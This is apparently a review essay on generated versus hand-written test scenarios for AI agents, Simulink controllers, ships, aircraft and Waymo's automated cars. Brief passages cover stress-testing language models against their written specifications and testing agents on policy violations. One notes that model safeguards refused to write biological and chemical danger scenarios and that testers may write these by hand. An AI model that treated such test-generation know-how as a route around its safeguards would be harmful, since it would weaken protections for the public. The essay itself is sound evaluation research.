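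A language model writes these checks and may misread the manual, so it separately writes a formal model of the procedure. A solver then searches for sequences of calls that satisfy the checks but violate the formal model, or the reverse. The program tries to repair any mismatch, and a person steps in only if that fails. Anand and colleagues produced 285 tasks this way, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. The solver can't detect a misreading that appears in both the checks and the formal model. The checks also don't cover what an agent writes to a customer, so they could not enforce the rule against revealing a suspicious-activity report.

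### Keeping only the scenarios that some model fails

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet needs that users leave unstated. In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's wireless earbuds, one each. The agent has to connect the earbuds, but it should also switch to mono sound and centre the balance so that each person hears all of the audio.

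To make scenarios hard, one language model drafts a scenario and another attempts it. If the attempt succeeds, the first model adds complications and the second tries again, until the second model fails or the loop reaches a limit. An author then refines the scenario, and two experts check that it's fair. A filter keeps only scenarios that at least one leading model fails and at least one passes. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 remaining scenarios.

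This doesn't mean it would fail half the requests it received on a real phone. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary scenarios and two models, each of which fails a different 50, or 5%. The filter keeps only the 100 scenarios that one of them fails, so each model fails 50% of the filtered set. With five such models, the filter keeps 250 scenarios and each model fails 20% of them, though each still fails 5% of the ordinary scenarios. The reported failure rate therefore depends on how many models the researchers used for filtering and how much the models' failures overlap.

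The filter can also distort rankings. A sixth model that fails 50 other scenarios is no better than the first five, but it would pass all 250. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter check that the set isn't biased toward any single model. This check helps with the models they used for filtering, but not necessarily with later ones.

Difficult scenarios are still useful for finding faults and for checking whether a new release fixes them. But to estimate how often an agent fails in service, testers need a random sample of real requests, including the easy ones.

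### When models disagree

Some AI companies publish the principles that their models should follow. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested such principles by looking for conflicts between them. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats.

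The researchers generated more than 410,000 scenarios and gave a diverse subset of about 300,000 to twelve models. Most of the scenarios have no known right answer, so the researchers measured how much the models disagreed. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from strongly favouring a value to strongly opposing it, and placed each model's answer on the scale. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the answers differed substantially across most of the models.

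Strong disagreement between models was a good sign of problems in the written principles. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five answers were problematic in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where the models strongly disagreed. If five different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may be at fault. For example, under the specification, models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also to restrict dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or a criminal, refusing breaks the first principle and helping may break the second.

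Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. It can only show where a problem may be, and someone still has to decide what the problem is. Zhang and colleagues used three language models as judges, and their verdicts agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 where 1 is perfect agreement. One judge faulted an answer about loan decisions because it had no disclaimer about financial advice, while another accepted it as an educational example. Zhang and colleagues see such splits as useful evidence of unclear wording, but the splits also suggest that a single pass rate may be unreliable.

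### Coverage when inputs are free text

Unlike the combinations in the earlier pedestrian table, the sentences a customer might type cannot all be listed, so testers can only label sentences and count the labels. *M³-Test* (2026) says in a discussion of combinatorial testing that "the factorization determines the guarantee", meaning that a suite covers combinations only of the factors that someone chose to separate.

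Tuan and Sanyal label scenarios by regulation, and a regulation counts as covered once it has one scenario. They describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A suite with ten sanctions scenarios could miss this error if all the names were English. Adding "name with accents" as a value would fix that gap, but someone would first have to think of it.

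Rules can also interact. *EDGEGEN* (2026) extracts individual rules from a company's policy and generates tests for combinations of them, much as a covering array does with parameters. But most combinations contain rules that never apply to the same request. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) uses 30 invented companies with about 29 rules each (882 in total), which makes roughly 400 possible pairs per company. It found only 232 feasible interactions across all 30, about eight per company. Zhang and colleagues' values combine more freely, and even their 150,000 pairs are less than 3% of the 5.5 million possible.

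Another approach measures how similar sentences are in meaning. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) converts sentences into lists of numbers and counts a sentence from an existing test set as covered if a generated sentence is close enough to it. For one test set, coverage was 8.9% with a distance limit of 0.4, 54.2% with 0.5 and 94.9% with 0.6. No limit is obviously right, so such a coverage figure means little unless the tester fixes the limit beforehand and uses it to compare test suites.

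*PROBE* (2026) defines coverage as the share of 20 policies that an agent broke at least once in 50 conversations. This gives no credit for tests that involve a rule without challenging it, but a low score could mean either weak tests or a good agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) takes the geometric mean of five kinds of coverage, including the share of supported language models that the tester tried. A suite with 100% on four of them and 10% on the fifth would score 63%, so testers should report the five figures separately.

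Language models can also leave gaps in a scenario set that none of these measures would show. In Zhang and colleagues' study, safeguards blocked many requests to write scenarios about biological and chemical dangers, so the final set contains too few of them. Testers who need those scenarios may have to write them by hand.

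## Comparisons with human-written suites, and what each costs

A direct comparison would give experts who write tests by hand and engineers with a generator the same system and the same number of hours, then count the faults each group finds. Very few researchers have done anything close to this. Most compare one generator with another, as in the experiments on simulated vehicles, so their results don't show what a good engineer would have found without a generator. The nearest studies either let a program vary tests that engineers wrote or give human testers different amounts of help.

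### Searching around an engineer's test

Simulink is a graphical tool for designing control software, such as a cruise control, from connected blocks. A Simulink test has a sequence that sets the inputs over time and an assessment that checks the outputs. *Simulation-based Testing of Simulink Models with Test Sequence and Test Assessment Blocks* (Formica, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presents HECATE, a tool that turns one of these tests into a family of scenarios.

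An engineer's test for an electric bike might set the requested motor speed to 10 revolutions per minute. The engineer replaces the 10 with a parameter and gives it a range, such as 0 to 170. HECATE converts the test's assessment into a robustness value, then tries different parameter values until it finds a negative robustness value or reaches its simulation limit.

Formica and colleagues compared HECATE with S-TaLiRo, an established tool that searches the whole range of possible inputs. They used 16 Simulink models, including some from Toyota and Lockheed Martin, and ran each tool 50 times per model with up to 300 simulations per run.

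| | HECATE | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a failure | 98.1% | 72.0% |
| Average simulations needed, when successful | 28 | 100 |
| Average time needed, when successful | 149 seconds | 817 seconds |

HECATE's main advantage was that a person had chosen where it searched. But for ten of the 16 models, no suitable test existed, so the researchers wrote one themselves. They aimed their tests at critical parts of the input range and planted faults in the models that had met their requirements. They expect engineers who know a model well to get better results. A badly placed test could give worse results, because HECATE searches only near its starting test. On a model of five cars in a line, HECATE found a failure in 70% of runs, compared with 74% for S-TaLiRo.

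The benchmark does not show how many failures the original tests would have found without any variation. A separate case study gives one example, using a ready-made 400-second city drive for a hybrid car. Without variation, the simulated car always stays within 0.5 km/h of the requested speed. Formica and colleagues let HECATE raise the requested speed by up to 4 km/h in each quarter of the drive. The car failed on the 13th simulation, after about four minutes.

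In the original drive, which passed the test, the car stands still for the first ten seconds. HECATE made a small change, so that the requested speed was 3.8 km/h from the start. The controller stays in a start-up mode until the engine reaches 800 revolutions per minute, which took more than a second, and by then the car had missed its deadline for getting within 1.5 km/h of the requested speed. The original test could not reveal this delay. The researchers had chosen the deadline, so someone still has to decide whether the delay matters to a driver.

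### Two controllers under development

Marzella, Bisceglia and colleagues (2025), in *Test Case Generation for Simulink® Models*, used HECATE to test two early designs for an electric bike's motor controller. The engineers had previously tried a few standard speed profiles with smooth, limited changes and checked the results by eye. The researchers and the engineer who built the models together wrote six parameterised tests and three requirements: the motor must not turn backwards, exceed the legal speed limit or go faster than the rider requests.

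HECATE found failures in 30 of the 36 combinations of controller, test and requirement, taking an average of 77 minutes on a laptop. The engineer confirmed all 30, but they came from far fewer causes. One controller kept switching between its driving and braking modes and became unstable. Both controllers needed better tuning. The engineer had expected some problems because the models did not yet include mechanical brakes, gears or the rider's own effort, and these omissions caused some of the failures.

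Marzella and colleagues set HECATE to choose parameter values at random rather than through a guided search, so the improvement over the engineers' earlier testing came from varying the profiles and checking the results automatically. The engineer now uses HECATE for testing and said that writing down the inputs and requirements precisely was useful in itself.

In *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller*, Formica, Pantelic and colleagues (2023) used HECATE throughout the development of a cruise control. HECATE found failures in 14 of 21 versions, after an average of 3.8 simulations. To set the limits for the comfort requirements, two of the researchers had to try different levels of acceleration and braking in a driving simulator.

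HECATE found no problem in the other seven versions, but this was weak evidence that they were sound. A later review, *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge* (Formica, Lawford and Menghi, 2025), reports that an extended HECATE, which reads requirements from tables, found failures in three versions of the cruise control that the earlier tool had missed.

### Giving the search a hint

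ATheNA also uses an engineer's knowledge, but as a hint about which inputs look dangerous instead of a complete test. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, combine two scores:

combined score = p × robustness value + (1 − p) × hint

The program searches for inputs with a low combined score. If the rule is that a car must stay below 120 mph, an engineer might add the hint "average braking minus average throttle", which is lowest when the driver accelerates hard and brakes little. With p = 0.5, the rule's score and the hint's score count equally.

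A run counts as a failure only if it violates the requirement, so a bad hint can waste simulations but can't produce a false failure.

The researchers tested ATheNA on 39 problems, each with one requirement and a set of allowed inputs. They ran 50 searches per problem, each with up to 300 simulations. The table gives the share of searches that found a failure, overall and for four of the problems.

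| Problem | Robustness only | Hint only | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 39 | 57.5% | 57.3% | 65.4% |
| Speed stays below 120 mph for 20 seconds | 18% | 78% | 78% |
| Fourth gear stays engaged for 2.5 seconds | 4% | 62% | 50% |
| Speed stays below 35 mph for 4 seconds at low engine speed | 100% | 40% | 96% |
| Five cars in a line keep their distance | 62% | 42% | 80% |

The mix beat both alternatives by about 8 percentage points on average, but on ten of the 39 problems it did worse than the better of the two single scores, by up to 24 points. Choosing the best value of p for each problem raises the average to 69.4%. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those values after seeing the results.

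The researchers, not industry engineers, wrote the hints after studying the models. They also asked two undergraduates to write hints for six of the problems. The students had only a short description of each model and took about six minutes per hint. Eight of their 12 hints led to a failure in a single search of up to 1,500 simulations. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not run the same long search without the hints, so some of those failures may have been easy to find without them.

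### Testers with a list and testers with templates

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared people who had help from CheckList, their method for testing language software, with people who did not. CheckList gives testers a list of capabilities to consider, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events. It also provides templates such as "I [negation] [verb] the [thing]", which can produce "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences.

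The researchers recruited 18 people with experience of language software and gave them two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The model is long out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful. Six worked without help, six had the list, and six had the list and the templates.

| Average per person | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
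| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools found nearly three times as many bugs as people without help. The list alone accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs. Adding templates gave each test 40 times as many examples but found only 0.7 more bugs. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Ribeiro and colleagues still think the variety helped, because some people without templates tested the right idea with too few examples to expose a problem.

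A "bug" here is a test whose failures the tester rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity, so two tests of the same weakness could count as two bugs. When someone who had written none of the tests rated the failures again, the overall results were almost the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial product that classifies text as positive or negative. The team thought of about 30 tests and, with the researchers' help, implemented about 20. The team found many previously unknown bugs, even though Microsoft had tested the product extensively and customers were already using it. There was no control group, and the team might have found some of those bugs in five hours of concentrated work without CheckList.

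If the same pattern holds for vehicles, much of an ontology's value may come from reminding people what to consider. A two-page list of road users, weather conditions and common mistakes would provide some of that value and take far less work than a complete input model. The CheckList experiment can't show whether a full ontology would be worth the extra effort, because nobody in it had to encode a domain first.

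### The 22 Imazu encounters

Developers of self-steering ships often use the Imazu problem, an expert-written suite from 1987. It has 22 encounters: four with one other ship, seven with two and eleven with three (*Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles*, 2024). That paper uses all 22 to check a guidance method for a fast hydrofoil vessel.

A small shared suite makes algorithms easy to compare, but developers can tune their software to pass it. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021), a survey of published work, found that researchers often tested ship navigation on just a few scenarios they had designed by hand.

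Larger sets can be generated in several ways. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* spreads samples evenly over the possible traffic situations, then uses rules to select the hazardous ones. Frey, Kargén and Varró (2025), in *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, start from the international collision regulations (COLREGS). Their program generates kinds of encounter, works out where the ships could be, and then gives each ship an exact position.

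The regulations are hard to use as a test oracle because they were written for human sailors and leave room for judgement. When two ships cross, the ship that has the other on its right must give way, and the second ship should hold its course and speed. A ship with one vessel approaching from each side may therefore have to turn for the one on its right and hold its course for the one on its left. Frey and colleagues warn that the rules become ambiguous in encounters like this with several ships. The expert-written Imazu suite has the same problem, because 18 of its 22 encounters have more than one other ship.

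Published fault counts from running the Imazu encounters and a generated suite on the same software are hard to find, but a rough calculation shows how much the 22 encounters could leave out. Suppose each other ship can approach head-on, cross from the right, cross from the left, overtake the test ship or be overtaken by it. If the order of the ships doesn't matter, there are 5 combinations with one other ship, 15 with two and 35 with three. The Imazu encounters can include at most 22 of those 55 combinations, each with one fixed arrangement of ships.

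A generated suite with all 55 wouldn't necessarily find more faults. Experts may have chosen the 22 hardest, and a generator can fill its suite with easy encounters or traffic that would never occur. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) notes that there are still few systematic ways to generate many varied, dangerous encounters in realistic traffic.

### When generation costs less

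Suppose that encoding a domain takes F hours. Each written test takes h hours and each generated test takes s hours, including the time people spend running it and reviewing the result. Then n written tests take hn hours, and n generated tests take F + sn hours. The two are equal when

n = F / (h − s)

With invented figures of 400 hours for F, 2 hours for h and 0.02 hours (72 seconds) for s, the two methods take the same total time at 400 / (2 − 0.02), or about 202 tests.

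| Number of tests | Written (hours) | Generated (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 402 |
| 202 | 404 | 404 |
| 300 | 600 | 406 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 420 |

These figures favor generation for any large suite, assuming that a generated test is as useful as a written one. Suppose instead that 15,000 generated tests find only the faults that 300 written tests find. The generated suite then takes 400 + 300 = 700 hours and the written one takes 600, even though each additional generated test takes only a hundredth as long as a written one.

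More generally, suppose it takes r generated tests to find as much as one written test. Generation then costs less only if the alternative is a written suite of more than

F / (h − rs)

tests. With r = 50, as in the example, the threshold rises from 202 written tests to 400. With r = 100, the bottom of the fraction is zero, and generation never becomes cheaper.

The result also depends heavily on review time. If one generated test in 20 fails and each failure takes half an hour to investigate, review alone adds 90 seconds per test, more than the 72 seconds assumed for each test in total. Grouping similar failures or using a better oracle can therefore save more time than a faster simulator. In the tests of language-model agents, review time for researchers who read every generated scenario grew with the size of the whole suite, not only with the number of failures.

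Comparing the time each method takes to find the same faults also leaves out faults that only one method can find. An expert may think of a vending machine falling onto the road, which a generator working from a list of cars and pedestrians will not produce, and a generator may try a combination that no expert would have bothered to write. If either scenario exposes a fault that could kill someone, a difference of 100 hours is a poor reason to drop one of the methods.

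### Running 32 tests instead of 2,700

A team can generate a large suite without running all of it each time. In *FAULTLENS*, Liu, Lyu and Zhang (2026) looked for the smallest useful selection of tests. They tested short AI-written programs that decide which database indexes to activate, a much simpler task than driving. Each program makes decisions over 60 rounds, and the full suite checks every round with 27 or 45 different inputs, depending on the setting, for a total of 1,620 or 2,700 tests.

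The researchers made faulty copies of 20 programs, for example by changing a threshold or shifting a decision to another round. They ran the full suite on the copies and recorded which tests exposed which faults. FaultLens uses the records from earlier programs to rank the tests. It chooses half of its selection by repeatedly adding the test that exposes the most faults the tests already chosen miss. It chooses the other half without using past faults, to cover different kinds of input and different rounds.

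The table gives the share of 582 faults in later programs that each selection exposed.

| Tests run | Past faults only | FaultLens mix | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 76.9% |
| 16 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| 32 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

With 32 tests, FaultLens exposed 576 of the 582 faults while running at most 2% of the suite. But 32 random tests exposed 95.6%, so most of these faults were easy to find. The mix had a clearer advantage when the researchers withheld one type of fault from the records and tested only on that type. It then exposed 94.9% of the faults on average, compared with 84.6% for the selection based only on past faults. The mix still missed nearly a third of the faults that shifted decisions to a different round.

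The short suite depends on having run the long one first. The researchers needed more than four million runs to build their records, and the faults were artificial. They did not compare FaultLens with a hand-written suite, and they do not claim that it saves much time in their setting, where the full suite takes about 0.06 seconds. With a driving simulator that needs 20 seconds per test, 2,700 tests would take 15 hours and 32 would take 11 minutes. This would save time on running and reviewing tests, but someone would still have to encode the domain.

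### Hours that researchers reported

Real figures for F, h and s are scarce. The following come from the studies above. The figures in the CheckList rows are the length of the two-hour session divided by the average number of tests each person wrote, so they include the time for instructions.

| Work | Time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one language test without help | 21 minutes | Ribeiro and colleagues |
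| Writing one with the list | 12 minutes | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Writing one with the list and templates | 9 minutes | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Studying an unfamiliar Simulink model | about 5 hours | Formica and colleagues |
| Writing a search hint for one requirement | 5 to 6 minutes | Formica and colleagues |
| Building and testing one e-bike controller | about 100 hours | Marzella and colleagues |
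| Building and testing the cruise control | about 300 hours over eight months | Formica and colleagues |

Formica and colleagues' 2025 review lists 100 days for the e-bike work, but Marzella and colleagues reported about 100 hours for each of the two models in their own paper. Formica and colleagues use the e-bike and cruise-control projects to argue that researchers should study a few systems closely with domain experts instead of collecting results from many. Such studies would also produce better data on working time, since the experts could record how long each part takes.

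Neither project gives a value for F, because the reported hours include designing the controller as well as testing it. The ATheNA figures are more useful because they separate the time spent learning the models from the time spent writing hints. Studying seven models took about 35 hours, while writing hints for all 27 requirements took a little over two hours of meetings, plus short explanations of each model. An engineer who built the system would already know most of what an outside tester would have to learn, so the same encoding could take the development team far less time.

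## Crash records, industrial reports and approval rules

Crash records and reports from working fleets list situations that actually went wrong, so they help show whether any of the faults found in a simulator would have hurt someone in traffic, which a fault count alone can't show. Much of the public detail comes from Waymo, which has described how it chooses test scenarios. Outsiders can compare those choices with the ways its cars have since failed.

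### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used police records to reconstruct 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software to see what it would have done, so each run is a counterfactual test that changes the driver. The software replaced the driver who started the conflict in 52 runs and the driver who had to respond in 39.

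The software avoided every crash in the first group. In the second, it prevented 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8%, about three crashes, ended much as before, with another vehicle hitting the car from behind.

The perfect score mostly reflects ordinary lawful driving. Software that keeps to the speed limit and never drives drunk avoids creating many of these situations, so those runs are weak evidence of how it handles an emergency. The other 39 do test emergency handling, but each used one reconstruction and produced one outcome. The result could change if a police report misplaces a pedestrian's starting point by a metre, and Scanlon and colleagues left such uncertainty out of the study. Generating variations of each crash would have shown how much the outcome depended on these details.

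Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, added a comparison with a computer model of a good human driver, one who is sober and always watches the road. They call the model NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). In 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. These results are weak evidence about the cars now on the road, because a difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance and the work dates from 2022.

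Human crash records also contain the mistakes of people rather than automated cars, and better reconstruction can't fill that gap. The 2021 study warns that its sample may not represent the crashes automated cars would have if they were common.

### A suite of 13,000 conflicts

Waymo's collision-avoidance programme combines generation from rules with a lot of expert work. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that the company ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. That version had more than 13,000 scenarios. In each, another road user does something surprising and the car has to react.

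The engineers began with a description language that covers types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features. They combined these elements and removed combinations that lay outside the operating domain or could not lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming vehicles that both turn right. They then checked the result against American crash databases, recordings of near-crashes and Waymo's own driving data to make sure no known type of crash was missing and to set realistic speeds.

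People still had to turn each combination into tests by choosing parameter ranges and adding complications, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian. Most of the concrete scenarios came from a test track, where trained staff drove real vehicles past one another at a safe distance. Waymo then changed positions or speeds in software to make the encounter dangerous. Track driving gives the simulator real sensor data, but each scenario needs a plan, a crew and several rehearsals.

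Waymo uses the NIEON model as the oracle and sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software passes a group if it has no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model. A crash that the model also can't avoid doesn't count against the software, which deals with the problem of unavoidable crashes in the simulator experiments. To check that the results for a group reflect driving quality, the engineers run the model with faster and slower reactions. If the model's score barely changes, they add scenarios to the group.

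These verdicts depend in large part on choices people made. A crash between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians and cyclists. Because the software passes or fails by group, it can still pass if it hits a pedestrian whom the model would have avoided, as long as it makes up for this elsewhere in the group. The programme also does not cover collisions in which an uninvolved driver runs into the car after it brakes hard for a pedestrian.

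Waymo keeps the suite fixed between releases so that it can compare the releases' scores. A search that adapts to each release would give each one different tests. By contrast, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argued that every new system needs its own tests. Waymo uses other methods to look for unknown failures, such as simulated drives based on recorded traffic.

Even a fixed test suite needs people to interpret its results. One software release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor when pedestrians crossed in front of the car. The new software braked earlier and harder, while the old version had braked lightly and passed close by. Kusano and colleagues still judged the new behaviour more cautious, and the release met the criteria.

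### A quarter of the events were missing

Kusano and colleagues also checked the suite against events on the road. When a safety driver took over during testing, a simulation showed whether the car would have crashed otherwise. They reviewed 419 of these simulated collisions in which the car was responding to another road user. The suite did not cover 106 (25%) of them.

This is the most direct public measurement of whether a large, carefully built suite matches what happens on the road. It came after years of testing and a structured analysis of how San Francisco differs from suburban Arizona. Of the 106 missing events, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the suite did not include, even though the engineers had already identified street parking as one of the main differences between the two areas. They had the right concept but too few variations of it, and generation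 should be good at filling that kind of gap.

The engineers added scenarios for the missing events, and Kusano and colleagues argue that repeating this process makes the suite converge on a representative set. That is plausible, but they report only one such check. The evidence would be stronger if they checked a second batch of events and found a much smaller share missing from the suite. The check also depends on someone's judgement of whether an existing scenario is similar enough to an event to cover it.

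### Waymo's simulator in 2026

Waymo can now produce scenes much more flexibly with a "world model", a neural network that generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would record (Waymo, 2026). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, move other road users, or alter the road layout. They can also replay a recorded drive with the car behaving differently, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

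This reduces the old dependence on track recordings. It also weakens the objection that a generator can only recombine what its authors listed, since the network's training data cover far more of the world than any ontology does. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. A person still has to request such scenarios and decide what the car should do in them. Waymo reports billions of simulated miles, but its description of the world model gives no count of the faults found with it.

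### Construction closures on the freeway

The failures that stopped Waymo's freeway service in November 2026 involved ordinary road situations. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the date as 5 November. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car holds back the vehicles behind it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

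Waymo cars also drove into construction zones on 18 May, and the company afterwards faced restrictions and took corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo's 2022 collision-avoidance suite would not have contained these incidents. It covered only streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph and conflicts started by someone else, and a car that drives into a closed lane starts the conflict itself. A suite of 13,000 scenarios can therefore leave out a whole kind of failure by design, though Waymo may have tested closures with its other methods.

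A scenario family derived from traffic rules could easily have included the road closure. The rule is that a car must not enter a closed road, and the method Bruto da Costa and colleagues used on the Highway Code would turn it directly into a scene. An illustrative input model might look like this.

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What marks the closure | cones, barriers, lorry with an arrow sign, patrol car | 4 |
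| Lanes closed | one, several, all | 3 |
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Vehicle ahead | none, leaves the closed lane, drives into the closure | 3 |
| Closure on the car's map | yes, no | 2 |

The 216 scenarios would take 72 minutes to run at 20 seconds each. The vehicle ahead matters because works lorries may legally enter a closure, and a car that follows the vehicle in front might go in after one. The same scenes with the closure removed would serve as counterfactual tests, to catch software that passes only because it refuses to drive near any cones.

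Existing research tools might not have produced this family. Sun and colleagues could not test any of their 12 motorway rules, and the ontology that Klück and colleagues used does not include road infrastructure.

The traffic break is a harder case. A generator that models patrol cars only as vehicles could produce one driving slowly across several lanes, and the car under test might overtake it at a safe distance. An oracle that checks only for collisions would pass that run. The test can catch the error only if someone has specified that drivers must stay behind the patrol car.

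By November, nobody needed a generator to think of testing construction zones, because the May incidents had already suggested it. The later failures may mean that the tests of the fix varied the closures too little, that the simulator modeled them inaccurately, or that the fix worked only partly. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and more scenarios would help only with the first.

### Searching around recorded crashes

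Crash records can supply parameter ranges for a family of scenarios as well as individual cases. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) started with 143 video-recorded crashes in China, each between two passenger vehicles. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, so Zhou built one logical scenario in which the test car approaches a slowing vehicle from behind. Its four parameters are the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and the braking of the car in front. Dividing the parameter ranges into steps gave 60,480 concrete scenarios.

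The search picks a scenario it has already run, changes one parameter, and looks for the nearest scenarios it has not yet tried. It usually moves towards more dangerous scenarios but sometimes accepts a safer one to avoid getting stuck among near-identical crashes. Zhou compared it with three other methods on Baidu's Apollo software and reports a budget of 11,000 tests.

| Method | Tests ending in a crash | Crash scenarios found |
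|---|---|---|
| New search | 23.0% | 96.8% |
| Same search without the nearest-untried step | 13.6% | 78.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77.3% |
| Random | 4.4% | 25.1% |

The last column is a share of the crash scenarios that the four methods found between them, so it could look high even if all four had missed most of the crashes. The random tests allow a rough check. If 4.4% of the whole family ends in a crash, there are about 2,640 crash scenarios. The new search found about 2,530, which is 96% of them. It therefore seems to have found nearly every crash in the family with less than a fifth of the runs. (The random tests found about a quarter of every category, which suggests that they numbered closer to 15,000. If so, the new search had a smaller budget and its lead is larger than it appears.)

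The scenario family covers a much narrower range of conditions than the crash records behind it. Zhou set it on a straight, dry, six-lane road in clear daylight, with no traffic lights and nothing blocking the view. Most of these conditions were the most common ones in the data, but few crashes had all of them at once. If the conditions were independent, only about 3% of the 143 crashes, or five, would match the whole description. They aren't fully independent, so the true number may be higher. Still, combining the most common value of each condition can produce quite an unusual scenario, and 97% coverage of this family leaves out the wet junctions and hidden vehicles that also appear in the records.

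### Encounters between aircraft

Aviation has a longer history of generating tests from recorded traffic. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. To test it, engineers build a statistical model of encounters from radar recordings. The model contains the probability of each combination of altitude, speed and climb rate, and of each change from one moment to the next. A program can draw millions of new encounters from this model that resemble real traffic without copying any single recording.

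Engineers simulate every encounter with the system and without it. They count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and calculate

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

If a million encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without the system and 200 with it, the ratio is 0.1. Because the encounters have realistic probabilities, this ratio estimates the system's effect on safety in the air. Waymo's suite can't support such an estimate because, as Kusano and colleagues explain, its scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur.

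The task is also easier for aircraft than for road vehicles. Most tests need only two aircraft and a few variables, and no parked vehicles block the view. But the model describes recorded traffic, so it needs new data when drones or new routes change the airspace.

Random sampling is a slow way to find the failures that remain in a good system. Adaptive stress testing, developed for ACAS X, a newer family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, searches for these failures directly. It chooses the outcome of every random event in the simulation, such as a pilot's delay or the other aircraft's next turn. The search receives a large reward for a near collision and a penalty for improbable outcomes. Formally, it tries to maximise the sum of the outcomes' log probabilities among runs that end in failure, which yields the most likely way for the system to fail.

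Suppose one near collision requires a slow pilot (probability 1 in 50) and an unexpected levelling-off by the other aircraft (1 in 20), for a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. Another requires five separate moves, each with a probability of 1 in 20, for a combined probability of 1 in 3.2 million. An ordinary search for violations would rank the two equally, but adaptive stress testing ranks the first higher because it is more likely, and engineers have more reason to fix it. Like other guided searches, adaptive stress testing finds examples of failure but does not estimate the failure rate, so it supplements the sampled encounters.

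Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to cars. Zhou cites this work as evidence that reinforcement learning can uncover dangerous scenarios, but cautions that training can be unstable and slow. A more basic difficulty is that penalizing improbable moves requires a believable model of how likely each move is, and city traffic is much harder to model than two aircraft.

### What developers report

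Engineers have also used ontology-based generation in industry. In *On the industrial application of combinatorial testing for autonomous driving functions*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2019) followed the process for emergency braking from building the ontology to running the tests, and concluded that it works in practice. Their case study is evidence that a company can carry out the method. The later experiment by Klück and colleagues is more useful as evidence that the method finds more faults than the alternatives.

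Surveys suggest that most teams have relied on other sources. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed developers at ten companies and collected 100 survey responses. Respondents could name more than one source for the scenarios in their track tests.

| Source of scenarios | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Common situations on real roads | 80% |
| Driving experience | 57% |
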